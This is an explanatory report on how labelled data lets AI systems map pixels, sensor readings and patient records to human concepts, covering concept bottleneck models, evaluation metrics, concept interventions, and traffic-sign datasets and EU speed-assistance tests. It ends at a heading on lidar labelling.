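# Mapping Raw Data to Human Concepts in Deployed AI Systems, and the Labelled Data This Takes

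## What it means to map raw data to human concepts

Mapping raw data to human concepts means computing, from the numbers an AI system receives, whether something that people have a word for is present. The numbers may be pixel values from a camera, distances from a laser scanner, or codes, doses and test results from a hospital database. People describe the roads and patients in this data with words such as "pedestrian" or "diabetes", and they give their reasons in those words too.

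*Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) gives two examples of the gap between raw data and human concepts. A self-driving car may carry many sensors, each producing high-dimensional range and vision data, whereas a human brain has already turned the view into trees and street signs. A system that advises clinicians may take in tens of thousands of variables about a patient's diagnoses, drugs and procedures, whereas a doctor has terms like "sepsis" (a life-threatening reaction to infection) or "hypertension" (high blood pressure) for particular combinations of those variables. Methods for getting from the variables to the terms existed in 2017, including several algorithms for identifying diabetes from many inputs, but they generally needed large amounts of training data in which "both the raw input and the associated concept are given".

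The group, which included legal scholars, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, wanted to know whether an AI system could explain its decisions as the law sometimes requires people to. They defined an explanation as a description, in terms people can interpret, of how a decision-maker got from the inputs to the conclusion. It should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar cases were decided differently.

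An auditor can test how income affects a loan-approval system by changing the applicant's income, running the system again and comparing the results, without looking inside. This requires no mapping because income is already a human concept, and *Selective Concept Models* (2023) makes the same point about tabular data in general. Doshi-Velez and colleagues considered a harder case, a security system that works from pictures of faces. To show that it does not discriminate by gender, an auditor would need a second face that matches the first in every way except gender, and no single pixel represents gender. A finding that one pixel influenced the decision could be true but useless. The group thought that AI systems could, for the most part, supply the explanations the law requires of people, but where the inputs are pixels or billing codes, this depends on mapping them to human concepts, which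 in turn depends on labelled data.

### Inputs, concepts and decisions

The knee X-rays in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) illustrate three terms used in this report. The *raw input*, x, is the data before any interpretation, here the pixels of one X-ray. The *concepts*, c, are properties that people can name and judge, here ten clinical findings such as bone spurs or a narrowed joint space. The *decision*, y, is a grade for the severity of arthritis. Whether a property is a concept or a decision depends on what the system is for. Sepsis is the decision y in a system that warns of sepsis, but one of the concepts c in a system that recommends treatment.

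A *concept label* is a recorded judgement about one input, such as that an X-ray shows a bone spur. An input together with its concept labels is an item of *paired data*, (x, c), or a triple, (x, c, y), if the decision is also recorded. Such data take a lot of work to produce. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely used collection of 11,788 bird photographs. For each photograph, one annotator recorded whether each of 312 attributes was present and how certain the judgement was. That comes to about 3.7 million judgements.

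A neural network does not go from pixels to concepts in one step. Its earlier layers rewrite x as an *embedding*, z, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers, and its later layers compute the concepts from z. If the embedding has lost some detail of the X-ray, no later layer can get it back. The whole path from x to c is the *concept predictor*, g. Where a system then computes its decision from the concepts, the part that does so is the *task predictor*, f. Koh and colleagues studied models in which the decision depends on the input only through the predicted concepts, so that

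ŷ = f(ĉ), where ĉ = g(x).

The hats mark predictions. A radiologist who reads ĉ on a screen sees the network's estimate of the findings, which may differ from c, the findings a radiologist would record. Concept accuracy measures how well ĉ matches c, and task accuracy measures how well ŷ matches y, so one can be high while the other is low.

### Defining a concept and detecting it

To get concepts into a system, someone has to decide which ones to use and what each one means, and then a program has to connect each one to patterns in the data. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 papers on models of Koh's type, calls the first task semantics and the second grounding. Plainer names are "defining" and "detecting". For sepsis, defining means that clinicians agree on which signs of infection and organ failure count, and detecting means computing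 from a patient's vital signs and blood tests whether those signs are present. A system can have a careful definition but a very poor detector, or a detector that reliably tracks something slightly different from what the clinicians meant.

Mapping data to concepts can start from the concepts or from the data. Many early projects took a list of concepts from domain experts and trained a network to detect them. Other researchers let an algorithm find recurring patterns first, then ask a person or a language model to name them. Most of the evidence for both approaches comes from images. Knab and colleagues found that over 80% of the papers they reviewed dealt with images alone, so conclusions about patient records often rely on extrapolating from image studies.

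An experiment on sheep shows how little a definition achieves by itself. In *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?*, Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán (2026) wanted to grade pain from photographs of sheep's faces. Veterinary researchers had already defined the signs of pain in a scale that lists states of the ears, eyes and nose, such as a rotated ear or a partly closed eye, and ranks them by severity. Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán built a network that had to grade pain from eight numbers, one for each state on the scale. When they trained it with labels for the state of each facial region, it identified the right state 80.1% of the time.

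Then they removed those labels and kept everything else, including the wording of the scale. The pain grades were as good as before. Their agreement with the recorded grades went from 0.524 to 0.528, on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Accuracy on the states fell to 10.9%. The eight numbers still had the scale's names attached, and the pain grade still depended entirely on them, but they no longer measured what the names describe. This suggests that the paired data had connected the names to the faces.

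### How a network learns a concept from paired data

Once people have defined a concept and collected labels, detecting it is ordinary supervised learning: a program adjusts a network until its outputs match known answers. Take one X-ray with a bone spur, so that c = 1. The network computes the embedding z, forms a weighted sum of its entries, w·z + b, and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The number that comes out, p, is the predicted probability of a bone spur. Suppose p = 0.2, which is a poor prediction. The usual measure of how poor is the cross-entropy loss,

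L = −[c ln p + (1 − c) ln(1 − p)].

With c = 1, only the first term remains. The loss is 1.61 at p = 0.2 and would have been 0.11 at p = 0.9. It grows without limit as p approaches 0, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses.

The program next works out how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. For the weights w this slope is (p − c)z, and the program takes a small step, of size η, in the downhill direction:

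w ← w − η(p − c)z.

In the example, p − c is −0.8, so the step adds 0.8ηz to w. The next X-ray with a similar embedding will get a higher score for bone spurs. The program uses the chain rule to update the earlier layers in the same way, so the embedding changes as well. With ten concepts, the program adds up ten losses. In practice, as *Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes, it averages the steps over small batches of examples and usually goes through the whole dataset hundreds of times.

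The update receives the label only as a 0 or a 1, with no reference to bone spurs, and gives more weight to whatever in the embedding tends to accompany the 1s. That could be the spur, or it could be a mark left by the X-ray machine at a clinic that treats many patients with spurs. *The New Associationism* (2026) notes that gradient descent, the general name for this downhill procedure, runs the same way whether or not people assigned the labels. This helps anyone hoping to replace human labellers, but it also means the procedure does not screen out bad labels.

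It also helps explain why the 2017 paper refers to *large* amounts of data. Suppose z has 512 entries and there are only 500 labelled X-rays. Barring an unlikely coincidence among the embeddings, some choice of w and b will separate the positives from the negatives perfectly, even if the labels are random. A perfect fit to those 500 examples would therefore be no evidence that the network had found bone spurs. More examples, and more varied ones, rule out solutions that fit only by accident.

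### Scoring a concept predictor

Researchers therefore test a concept predictor on labelled inputs kept out of training. Accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct, is close to useless as a score for a rare concept. The table uses invented counts to compare two detectors on 10,000 patients, 100 of whom have sepsis.

| Invented example | Always answers "no sepsis" | Trained detector |
|---|---|---|
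| Sepsis, flagged (true positives) | 0 | 80 |
| Sepsis, missed (false negatives) | 100 | 20 |
| No sepsis, flagged (false positives) | 0 | 220 |
| No sepsis, not flagged (true negatives) | 9,900 | 9,680 |
| Accuracy | 99.0% | 97.6% |
| Precision | undefined | 26.7% |
| Recall | 0% | 80.0% |
| F1 | 0 | 0.40 |

The detector that never finds a case has the higher accuracy. *Precision* is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, here 80 out of 300. *Recall*, which doctors call sensitivity, is the share of patients with the condition whom the detector flags, here 80 out of 100. Either is easy to inflate on its own. For example, a detector that flags everybody has perfect recall but, here, a precision of 1%. *F1* combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low. It leaves out the 9,680 easy negatives that raise accuracy.

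These three scores depend on a threshold, the predicted probability above which the detector flags a case. *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking.

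The literature disagrees on whether AUROC suits rare concepts. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) rejects accuracy for rare concepts and adopts AUROC because it is robust to imbalance. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) ran sanity tests on a range of scores, using missing or superfluous concept labels. Accuracy and AUROC each failed at least one test, mainly because they handle rare concepts poorly, while F1 passed.

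The two positions can be reconciled. AUROC does not change when a condition becomes rarer, which makes it good for comparing predictors across concepts but also means it cannot show how many flags will be false alarms. The trained detector in the table flags 80% of the sepsis cases and 2.2% of the others. An ROC curve drawn with straight lines through that one point has an area of 0.89, yet 73% of the detector's alarms are false.

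This problem occurs with real products in hospitals. *ESR Essentials*, a guide for radiologists (Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues, 2025), describes a tool that looks for unsuspected blood clots in the lungs and has clearance in both Europe and the United States. It flags 94% of scans with a clot and 5% of scans without one. If half the scans contained a clot, as is roughly typical of studies submitted to regulators, its precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, would be about 95%. In a hospital where 3% of scans contain a clot, the same tool still has an accuracy of 95%, but its precision is 37% and its F1 is 53%.

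Accuracy can also make a predictor look worse than it is. In the sheep study, always guessing the most common state for each part of the face would have been 86.9% accurate, compared with the network's 80.1%. But the network detected 52.5% of the rotated ears, a sign of pain that made up 9.1% of the ear labels. Always guessing the most common state would have detected none.

Since 2017, researchers have disagreed about whether to pay for paired data on this scale. Some still have people define the concepts and label the examples. Others use models pretrained on huge collections of images and text to do the labelling, or look for concepts inside networks trained without concept labels. Still others would let systems decide without human concepts. They disagree on five questions: how many labels a concept needs, whether an accurate predictor has learned the concept or a proxy for it, whether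 the labels are correct, whether the mapping still works in a new hospital or on a new road, and whether anyone can add a concept after the decision.

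## The case for naming concepts first and having people label them

The most direct way to connect raw data with human concepts is for people to list the concepts and label examples of each. The main argument for this approach is that other people can check the results. Once radiologists have marked a few thousand X-rays for bone spurs, anyone can use labelled X-rays kept out of training to test whether a network detects bone spurs. A second radiologist can repeat the test or dispute individual labels. If nobody has tied a number inside a network to labels, there is nothing to test its name against, and the name may mean little, as in the sheep experiment.

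People can also correct a concept that has a fixed meaning. Suppose a smudge on an X-ray raises the score for bone spurs, so the system grades the knee as severely arthritic. A radiologist who sees the score can set it to zero and get a new grade without retraining the system. Koh and colleagues add that concepts can be easier to judge than the decision. For example, most people can say what colour a bird's wings are, but few could name the species. Knab and colleagues write that engineers can find out whether a mistake came from a badly detected concept or a bad rule for combining concepts, and repair only that part.

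In medicine, a decision may already be defined in terms of concepts. Radiologists grade knee arthritis on the Kellgren-Lawrence scale by looking for bone spurs, a narrowed joint space and similar findings, so a system that detects those findings and then computes a grade follows the same procedure. If a task has no agreed list of concepts, someone has to create one, and leaving out a relevant concept can make the system's decisions less accurate.

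### Attribute-based recognition

Researchers were building systems of this kind before deep learning became dominant in computer vision, and they called the nameable properties "attributes". In *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer*, Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009) wanted to recognize animals for which they had no training pictures. A program can learn what stripes and hooves look like from photographs of other animals. If someone then describes a zebra as striped and hoofed, the program can look for images that fit the description.

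ISTA's *A dataset for Attribute Based Classification* (2009) describes 30,475 images of 50 kinds of animal, with 85 attribute values for each kind. The values came from an older psychology table of how strongly people associate each attribute with each animal. Labelling each kind of animal required only 4,250 values, while labelling every image would have required about 2.6 million. But each value describes the animal in general and may be wrong for a particular photograph.

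Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009) labelled individual images in *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*. To decide whether two photographs show the same person, they trained 65 detectors for attributes such as "eyeglasses" and "smiling", ran them on both photographs and had a final classifier compare the scores. This reduced the error rate on a standard benchmark by 23.92% relative to the best earlier system. The detectors' accuracy ranged from 64.5% for wavy hair to 95.5% for whether a photo was in colour.

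Each detector needed at least 1,000 labelled faces, and collecting them became the main bottleneck. Kumar and colleagues hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They sent every job to three workers and kept only the labels on which all three agreed. In a month, they got over 125,000 confirmed labels from 6.5 million judgements for less than $5,000, or about four cents per confirmed label.

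They also built an alternative to named attributes, a "simile" detector that learns how closely a mouth or a pair of eyes resembles a particular person's. Training it takes photographs of that person and of other people, but no hand-made attribute labels. The similes reduced the error by 26.34%, slightly more than the named attributes did, and the two together reduced it by 31.68%. So named attributes helped to tell faces apart but missed information that is hard to put into words.

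End-to-end networks, which map pixels directly to a decision, soon became more accurate than the early attribute systems. Many researchers concluded that using human concepts meant giving up accuracy. Koh and colleagues tested this conclusion in 2020.

### The concept bottleneck model

Their method turns an ordinary network into a concept bottleneck model. The engineer picks a layer, resizes it to k units, one for each concept, and adds a penalty for disagreement between each unit and its label. For each training triple (x, c, y), with k concept labels c₁ to c_k, the *concept loss* adds up the errors on all the concepts,

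L_C = ℓ(ĉ₁, c₁) + … + ℓ(ĉ_k, c_k),

and the *task loss*, L_Y = ℓ(ŷ, y), measures the error in the decision. The function ℓ can be the cross-entropy described earlier for yes-or-no concepts, or the squared difference for graded ones.

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the concept predictor g and the task predictor f:

- *Independent* training fits g to the concept labels and, separately, fits f to predict y from the true labels c. The two parts meet only in use, when f receives the predictions ĉ instead of the clean labels it learned from.
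- *Sequential* training produces the same g, but f then learns from g's predictions and can adapt to their flaws. If g is unreliable on one concept, f can give that concept less weight.
- *Joint* training adjusts g and f together to minimize L_Y + λL_C, summed over all the examples.

The weight λ sets how heavily joint training penalizes concept errors relative to task errors. Joint training approaches sequential training as λ grows. As λ shrinks to zero, it produces an ordinary network whose k middle units need not correspond to any concept.

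Under independent and sequential training, the decision has no influence on g, so the output for "bone spur" is g's best match to the labels. Joint training can move that output away from the labels. Suppose a knee has severe arthritis but no spur, and raising the spur score from 0.1 to 0.3 would improve the predicted grade enough to lower L_Y by 0.05. The same change raises the cross-entropy for the spur by 0.25. With λ = 1, that increase is five times the reduction in L_Y, so the total loss rises. With λ = 0.01, the weighted increase is only 0.0025, so the total loss falls and training will favour the change. The score is still called "bone spur", but it now also carries information about the grade, which is a form of leakage. Knab and colleagues consider independent training the usual choice for limiting leakage and making corrections work, but it can require concept labels for training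 both parts.

### Grading knees and identifying birds

The knee X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study of people who have knee arthritis or are at high risk of it. Koh and colleagues used 36,369 observations, each of one knee at one visit, from 4,172 patients. They trained on 21,340 of these, tuned the models on 3,709 and tested on 11,320, with no patient in more than one group.

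Two radiologists gave each X-ray an overall grade, and a third settled the more important disagreements. Two also read the narrowing of the joint space, while a single reader judged each of the other findings. Koh and colleagues kept ten of the 18 findings the Initiative had recorded. They dropped the other eight because each was absent from at least 95% of the training X-rays, which left too few positive examples for the networks to learn from. Some of the remaining labels were assumptions. The Initiative had assessed findings other than narrowing only in patients whose X-rays showed arthritis in at least one knee at some visit, and the researchers entered "absent" for everybody else. This made the two lowest grades nearly impossible to tell apart, so the researchers merged them, leaving a scale from 0 to 3.

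For birds, Koh and colleagues used the Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB) photographs described earlier, which cover 200 species. Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011), in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, had hired Mechanical Turk workers to help prepare the collection. The workers were not bird experts, and where one recorded a red belly, another might record a reddish-brown one. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species: if more than half of the crow photographs had the label "black wings", every crow photograph got it. They then kept the 112 attributes that at least ten species shared. This replaced millions of individual judgements with 22,400 species-level labels, but the vote sometimes gave a bird a feature that its photograph does not show.

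The table gives the errors on the test images. For knees, these are root mean square errors, the square root of the average squared error. Each knee concept is measured in units of its own standard deviation, so always guessing the average would give an error of about 1.

| Training | Knee grade | Knee concepts | Wrong species | Wrong bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
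| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 0.680 (probe) | 17.5% | 9.3% (probe) |

On the knee data, predicting through the concepts did not reduce accuracy and may have improved it a little. On the bird data, it lowered accuracy. The joint model came within 2.4 percentage points of the ordinary network, but with λ at only 0.01, and the other two models were more than six points behind the ordinary network. The joint model's low concept error on birds is weaker evidence than it looks, because after the majority vote the species determines all 112 labels. A network that learns to recognize species therefore also gets better at predicting the concept labels.

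Koh and colleagues also trained a network to predict the concepts as a side task while basing its decision on its full embedding. It had the lowest error on birds, 16.2%. The concept labels therefore seem to have helped on birds, and the loss of accuracy seems to have come from restricting the decision to the concepts. But correcting a concept in this network has no effect on the decision.

The absolute scores for birds should be read with some caution. Caltech (2011) warns that CUB's test photographs may overlap with ImageNet, a large image collection on which engineers often pretrain networks. The overlap should matter less when comparing the bird models here, because they all started from a network pretrained on ImageNet.

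The entries marked "probe" come from a test of whether the ordinary networks had learned the concepts anyway. For each concept, the researchers trained a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of the network's internal values, to predict the labels. On birds, the probes' average F1 was 0.77, compared with 0.92 for the bottleneck models. On knees, their average correlation with the radiologists' findings was 0.72, compared with 0.84. These results support training on the concepts directly when people know in advance which ones they want. However, each network was trained for one narrow task, so the results are only weak evidence about what larger, more general models contain.

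Concept labels also made the knee images go further. A sequential model trained on about a quarter of the data graded knees as well as the ordinary network did with all of it. To see why this might happen, Koh and colleagues analysed a simplified case in which all the relationships are linear, with d input numbers, k concepts, and noise of variance σ_C² in the concepts and σ_Y² in the decision. Given many examples, an independent bottleneck model's error, beyond what the noise makes unavoidable, is at most

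(σ_Y² · k/d + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

times that of an ordinary model. With 1,000 inputs, ten concepts and a tenth as much noise in the concepts as in the decision, the ratio is 0.1. With equal noise, it is about 0.5. So concept labels help most when the concepts are few and people can judge them more consistently than the decision. On birds there was no comparable saving.

In one further test, the bottleneck did help on birds. The researchers cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. Each species was paired with one type of place during training, and the pairings were reshuffled for the test. The ordinary network misidentified the species in 62.7% of test images, and the bottleneck models in 48% to 50%. Many species share a concept such as "black wings", so during training it appeared against many backgrounds and no single background predicted it. The advantage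 depends on this sharing, which Koh and colleagues did not expect every set of concepts to provide.

### Correcting a predicted concept

Changing a predicted concept and recomputing the decision is called an *intervention*. Here is one with invented numbers. Suppose the task predictor computes the arthritis grade as

ŷ = 0.2 + 1.2ĉ₁ + 0.9ĉ₂ + 0.6ĉ₃,

where the three concepts are a narrowed joint space, a bone spur and hardened bone. For one knee the concept predictor gives 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, so the grade is 0.2 + 1.08 + 0.72 + 0.06 = 2.06. The radiologist looks at the X-ray, finds that the "spur" is a smudge and sets ĉ₂ to 0. The grade falls by 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, to 1.34, which rounds to 1 instead of 2.

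An intervention can show whether changing a factor would have changed the system's decision, which is one of the questions Doshi-Velez and colleagues wanted an explanation to answer. But it doesn't show how the same change would affect the knee. A concept can be a good predictor of arthritis without causing it, in which case treating the feature it names would not help the patient.

Koh and colleagues simulated interventions by replacing the model's concept predictions with the recorded labels. In the knee task, they corrected the concepts in a fixed order, starting with those whose correction had helped most on the tuning data. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error in the grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3. In the bird task, they corrected related attributes together, such as all the wing colours, and chose the groups at random. Accuracy improved substantially, but only after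 they had corrected several groups.

The training scheme affected how well this worked. Independent training gave the lowest error with all ten knee concepts corrected, although it had been slightly worse with none corrected. The example above suggests why. Suppose g's scores for spurs run only from 0.3, when there is no spur, to 0.7, when there is one. A task predictor trained sequentially on those scores needs a weight of 0.9 / 0.4 = 2.25 to make a spur worth 0.9 of a grade. If a radiologist enters a 0, the grade drops 0.675 below its proper level for a knee without a spur, because f was never trained on a score that low. A task predictor trained independently learned from zeros and ones, so it handles the correction properly.

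Joint training can also produce concept scores that don't match the findings closely enough for corrections to help. When Koh and colleagues trained a joint knee model with λ = 0.01, replacing its predicted concepts with the true ones made its grades slightly less accurate.

The simulations optimistically treat the person making the corrections as never making a mistake. In the bird simulations, the "true" values were the majority labels for the species, so each correction also gave the model information about the right answer. An intervention also repairs only one case. As *Posthoc Concept Bottleneck Models* points out, the model stays the same, so the next smudge can cause the same error.

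*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) replaced the simulated expert with 705 members of the public. In one study, people judged whether emails were fraudulent, using concepts such as "time pressure". In the other, they told two species of sparrow apart, using concepts such as "striped chest". Each person classified ten items, eight of which the model got right. Some people had no help, some saw only the model's answer, some saw its answer and its six concepts, and some could also change the concepts.

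| Help given | Correct on emails | Correct on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

The differences between the three kinds of help were not statistically significant in either study. About a third of the people who could edit the concepts never did. Excluding them raises the figure for sparrows to 86%, which is significantly better than the 79% for the answer alone, but makes no difference for emails. The people who chose to edit may have been more careful, although Bogani and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole gain, since it would have applied to the emails too.

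Participants used the corrections roughly as intended. For sparrows, they changed 33% of the wrongly detected concepts and 5% of the correctly detected ones. For emails, the figures were 22% and 9%, perhaps because people can disagree about whether an email conveys time pressure. Bogani and colleagues had also picked sparrow photographs in which every concept was visible and checked the labels by hand. Corrections therefore probably help real people somewhat when the concepts are clear and the task is unfamiliar, though much less than the 2020 simulations might suggest.

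### Growth of the field and the cost of labels

The survey by Knab and colleagues includes two papers from 2020 and 50 from 2025, but in some ways the field has become narrow as it has grown. Besides the concentration on images, nearly all the papers deal with classification, usually with one label per input, and most use a linear task predictor. Many of the newer papers keep the bottleneck but drop the human labels. Early work assumed a dataset with every concept labelled, which Knab and colleagues say is rarely available. Researchers have increasingly used pretrained models to choose and detect the concepts.

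Koh and colleagues did not have to pay for their two sets of labels, because both datasets already existed. Kumar and colleagues paid four cents per label in 2009, but for judgements that almost anyone can make, such as whether a person is wearing glasses, while identifying bone spurs takes a radiologist. Assessing all ten knee findings took twelve expert readings per knee, because two people read each of the two measures of narrowing. The overall grade took at least two more readings.

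Koh and colleagues acknowledge that needing labels is a drawback but argue that labelling can be worthwhile in medicine. Another training example may require an invasive or expensive procedure on another patient, while a doctor who has to look at the image anyway could record a few more findings at little extra cost. This works best for images that doctors are reading for the first time, because labelling an archive means paying experts to look at every image again.

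## How labelled data turns sensor readings into road signs and patient records into diagnoses

Road signs are easier for people to label than most concepts, because each country's government defines what its signs look like and what drivers must do at them, and most adults can tell a stop sign from a speed limit sign. The remaining task is to detect the signs. Objects in laser scans take more work to label because people have to mark them in three dimensions. Patient records are harder still, because no rulebook specifies which mix of codes, drugs and test results amounts to hypertension. Researchers have to write their own rules and then check them against clinicians' judgement.

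### From a camera frame to a speed limit

A camera frame can contain a dozen signs, some only a few pixels wide, along with billboards and shop fronts that resemble signs. *The Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset for Detection and Classification* (Ertler, Mislej and colleagues, 2019) uses one network to find the signs and another to identify them. The *detector* draws a rectangle, or bounding box, around each likely sign, whatever its kind. A program then cuts out the boxes, and a smaller *classifier* computes a probability for each of 313 kinds of sign and one for "other sign". The classifier also estimates whether the box contains a sign, which can catch some of the detector's mistakes.

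The team had first tried one network for both jobs, with poor results. They suspected that many signs were too small by the time the network had to classify them, and that the "other sign" class dominated training. With a separate classifier, they could balance the examples. Each training batch held three signs from each of 128 classes, plus 128 pieces of background.

To score the detector, they compared its boxes with boxes drawn by people, using *intersection over union* (IoU), which is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If one of two equal squares sits a fifth of its width to the side of the other, they share 0.8 of a square and cover 1.2, so the IoU is 0.67. An IoU above 0.5 counted as a match. The better of two versions found signs with an average precision (precision averaged over all levels of recall) of 88.4%. For both finding and naming signs, the mean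 average precision over the 313 classes was 83.4%.

Much of the difficulty came from small signs. When the researchers shrank the images from at most 4,000 pixels on the longer side to 2,048, average precision fell from 74.0% to 56.6% on the smallest signs and rose slightly on the largest. A car that must use lower-resolution images to process them fast enough in traffic will therefore tend to recognize signs later, when they are closer.

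Converting a sign into a speed limit requires no learning. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) includes a catalogue of national signs and the limit each one implies. The sign for the start of a motorway means 120 km/h for a car in Belgium, 130 in Czechia and 140 in Bulgaria. The classifier only has to output "motorway begins", and the system can then look up the limit for the country in a table. In the notation of the concept bottleneck model, the sign is the concept c, the limit is the decision y, and lawmakers have written the task predictor f. If Bulgaria lowers its limit, engineers can edit the table without labelling more photographs. Driving systems trained end to end, from pixels to steering, may have no such table.

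### How people label signs

Much early work used the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), which began as a competition in 2011. Each picture shows a single sign already cropped from the frame, often with several pictures of the same physical sign, so researchers could use the benchmark to test classification but not detection. It covers only 43 kinds of German sign, and neural networks did very well on it. Later collections cover more countries and more classes, as the table shows. Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026) assembled TS-1M from earlier datasets and other public sources, and the figures for it come from their paper, *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*.

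| Dataset | Region | Images | Classes | Labelled signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | Germany | Cut-out signs only | 43 | 51,839 |
| TT100K | China | 100,000, of which 10,000 show signs | 221 | 26,349 |
| Mapillary | Worldwide | 100,000 | 313 | 257,543 boxes, 82,724 with a class |
| TS-1M | Worldwide | Cut-out signs only | 454 | 1,267,558 |

The last total overstates the number of photographs, because Zhao and colleagues enlarged the collection by about 30% with rotated, recoloured or blurred copies. It contains roughly 975,000 originals. They also reviewed all 454 categories by hand and merged signs that mean the same thing, but they were checking the definitions, not each image. Most of the labels come from the makers of the source datasets.

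Ertler and colleagues describe labelling in more detail. Fifteen trained annotators went through a selection of street-level photographs that members of the public had uploaded to the platform Mapillary. They first rejected unusable pictures, then drew a box around every sign, and finally chose a class for each box.

Mapillary's existing detector first drew boxes around signs, and annotators then adjusted them, deleted false ones and added missing ones. Of the final boxes, 52% began as machine detections. The average IoU between a machine's box and the corrected one was 0.76, about the same as between a square and a copy shifted sideways by 14% of its width. Annotators also added an average of 2.6 signs per image that the detector had missed. The detector therefore saved some drawing, but its uncorrected output would have made a poor dataset.

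Choosing a sign's class was awkward because nobody had a complete list of the world's signs. The team collected thousands of template pictures from Wikimedia Commons, and a network sorted them by similarity to the sign on the screen, so the right one was usually near the top. If it wasn't, the annotator could search by text. The database stored the chosen template, and the team grouped the templates into classes afterwards.

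As a check, a second annotator reviewed 5,000 images containing 26,000 signs. They found that 0.5% of the boxes needed correcting, 0.89% of the signs had no box, and 2.45% of the boxes did not contain a sign. These error rates are low, but they do not measure how often people chose the wrong class.

Software labelled another 47,547 photographs of places near those in the hand-labelled ones. It worked out where each camera had stood, matched detections of the same physical sign across the pictures, and copied the human label over. This produced 87,358 further labels, but the detector may have missed some signs, so an unlabelled patch of image is not reliable evidence that no sign is there.

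### Rare and national signs

Only 32% of the boxes in the Mapillary collection were assigned one of the 313 classes. About a third were too small, blurred or hidden to classify. Others were direction signs, highway shields and the like. A further 45,365 either had no template selected or had one that the researchers left out of the list. A classifier trained on this collection should label such a sign "other sign", even in a clear photograph. The database keeps the templates, so the team can later turn some of these signs into new classes without sending the images back to annotators.

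A sign class on the list may still have too few labelled examples. In the Chinese dataset TT100K, only 45 of the 221 classes have more than 100. To measure the effect of scarcity, Zhao and colleagues looked at classes with fewer than 40 test images each, which had fewer than about 180 training images each. ResNet50, a standard image network, identified 92.6% of all test signs but 83.8% of the rare ones. CLIP, a vision-language model that they fine-tuned on the same labels, identified 95.3% of all test signs and 92.9% of the rare ones. CLIP's pretraining on captioned images apparently makes up for much of the shortage of labelled examples.

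CLIP still needed labelled data in this study. Given only the class names and no training on labelled signs, it identified 6.6% of the signs. Adding written descriptions of where each sign appears and what it requires raised this to 9.7%, and the best of the three models tested this way reached 17.5%. All three date from 2023 or earlier, so newer models may well do better without training on labelled signs. CLIP reached about 95% with paired data, which gives some idea of how much that data contributed.

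Differences between national sign designs were less of an obstacle than one might expect. In a separate test, the researchers removed a country's dataset from training, along with all other images from the same region. ResNet50 still recognized 84.6% of Polish signs, and CLIP recognized 97.2%. A sign found only in the excluded region would have had no training images, so these scores probably reflect designs that many countries share.

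### What European rules require of sign reading

Schwarzer reports in *Traffic sign recognition and ISA* that intelligent speed assistance is compulsory in all cars first registered in the EU from 7 July 2024. The system has to work out the current speed limit and show it to the driver. If the car exceeds the limit, the system must either warn the driver or try to hold the speed down, for example by reducing engine power. The driver can override the system by pressing harder on the accelerator, or switch it off until the car is next started.

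Manufacturers may use cameras, digital maps, satellite positioning or signals from other vehicles. The European Commission regards a combination of camera, positioning and up-to-date maps as the state of the art, but says a real sign with a number on it should always take precedence over other information in the car. For example, a map may give the limit as 80 where a temporary sign at roadworks shows 50.

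In one test, an approved testing organization puts up at least three different numerical signs, including both ordinary and electronic ones, in positions that are not in the car's map. The car must show the right number within two seconds of passing each sign. For every other numerical sign in the catalogue, the manufacturer can submit documents instead. A second test uses at least three signs that imply a limit without stating one, such as the sign at the entrance to a town.

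The third test is a 400 km drive on public roads. At least a quarter of the route must be urban, a quarter rural and a quarter motorway or similar, with at least 15% of the distance in darkness. The score is

TP_D = (distance with the correct limit / total distance counted) × 100%,

and a car needs 90% overall and 80% on each type of road. The route excludes some stretches from the count, namely those governed by a sign that is partly hidden, badly turned, missing or ambiguous, or that applies only at certain times or in certain weather, unless the manufacturer asks to include them. Passing is therefore evidence that the system copes with clean, standard signs.

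Measuring accuracy by distance also gives little weight to short streets. A car that misreads the sign on a 500-metre street is wrong for only about 0.1% of a 400 km test. In tests by Thatcham Research, a British testing organization, one car had the right limit for 91.3% of the distance but at only 74.3% of the points where the limit changed, according to Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*.

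The regulation requires tests of the displayed limit but does not prescribe a dataset, a list of classes inside the network or a minimum accuracy for the classifier. It also requires the manufacturer to keep the system reliable for at least 14 years after the car is built and to supply updates, free for the first seven years, that cover changes to the sign catalogue. A new numerical sign may need new training photographs as well as a new line in the table.

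### Labelling lidar and radar in three dimensions

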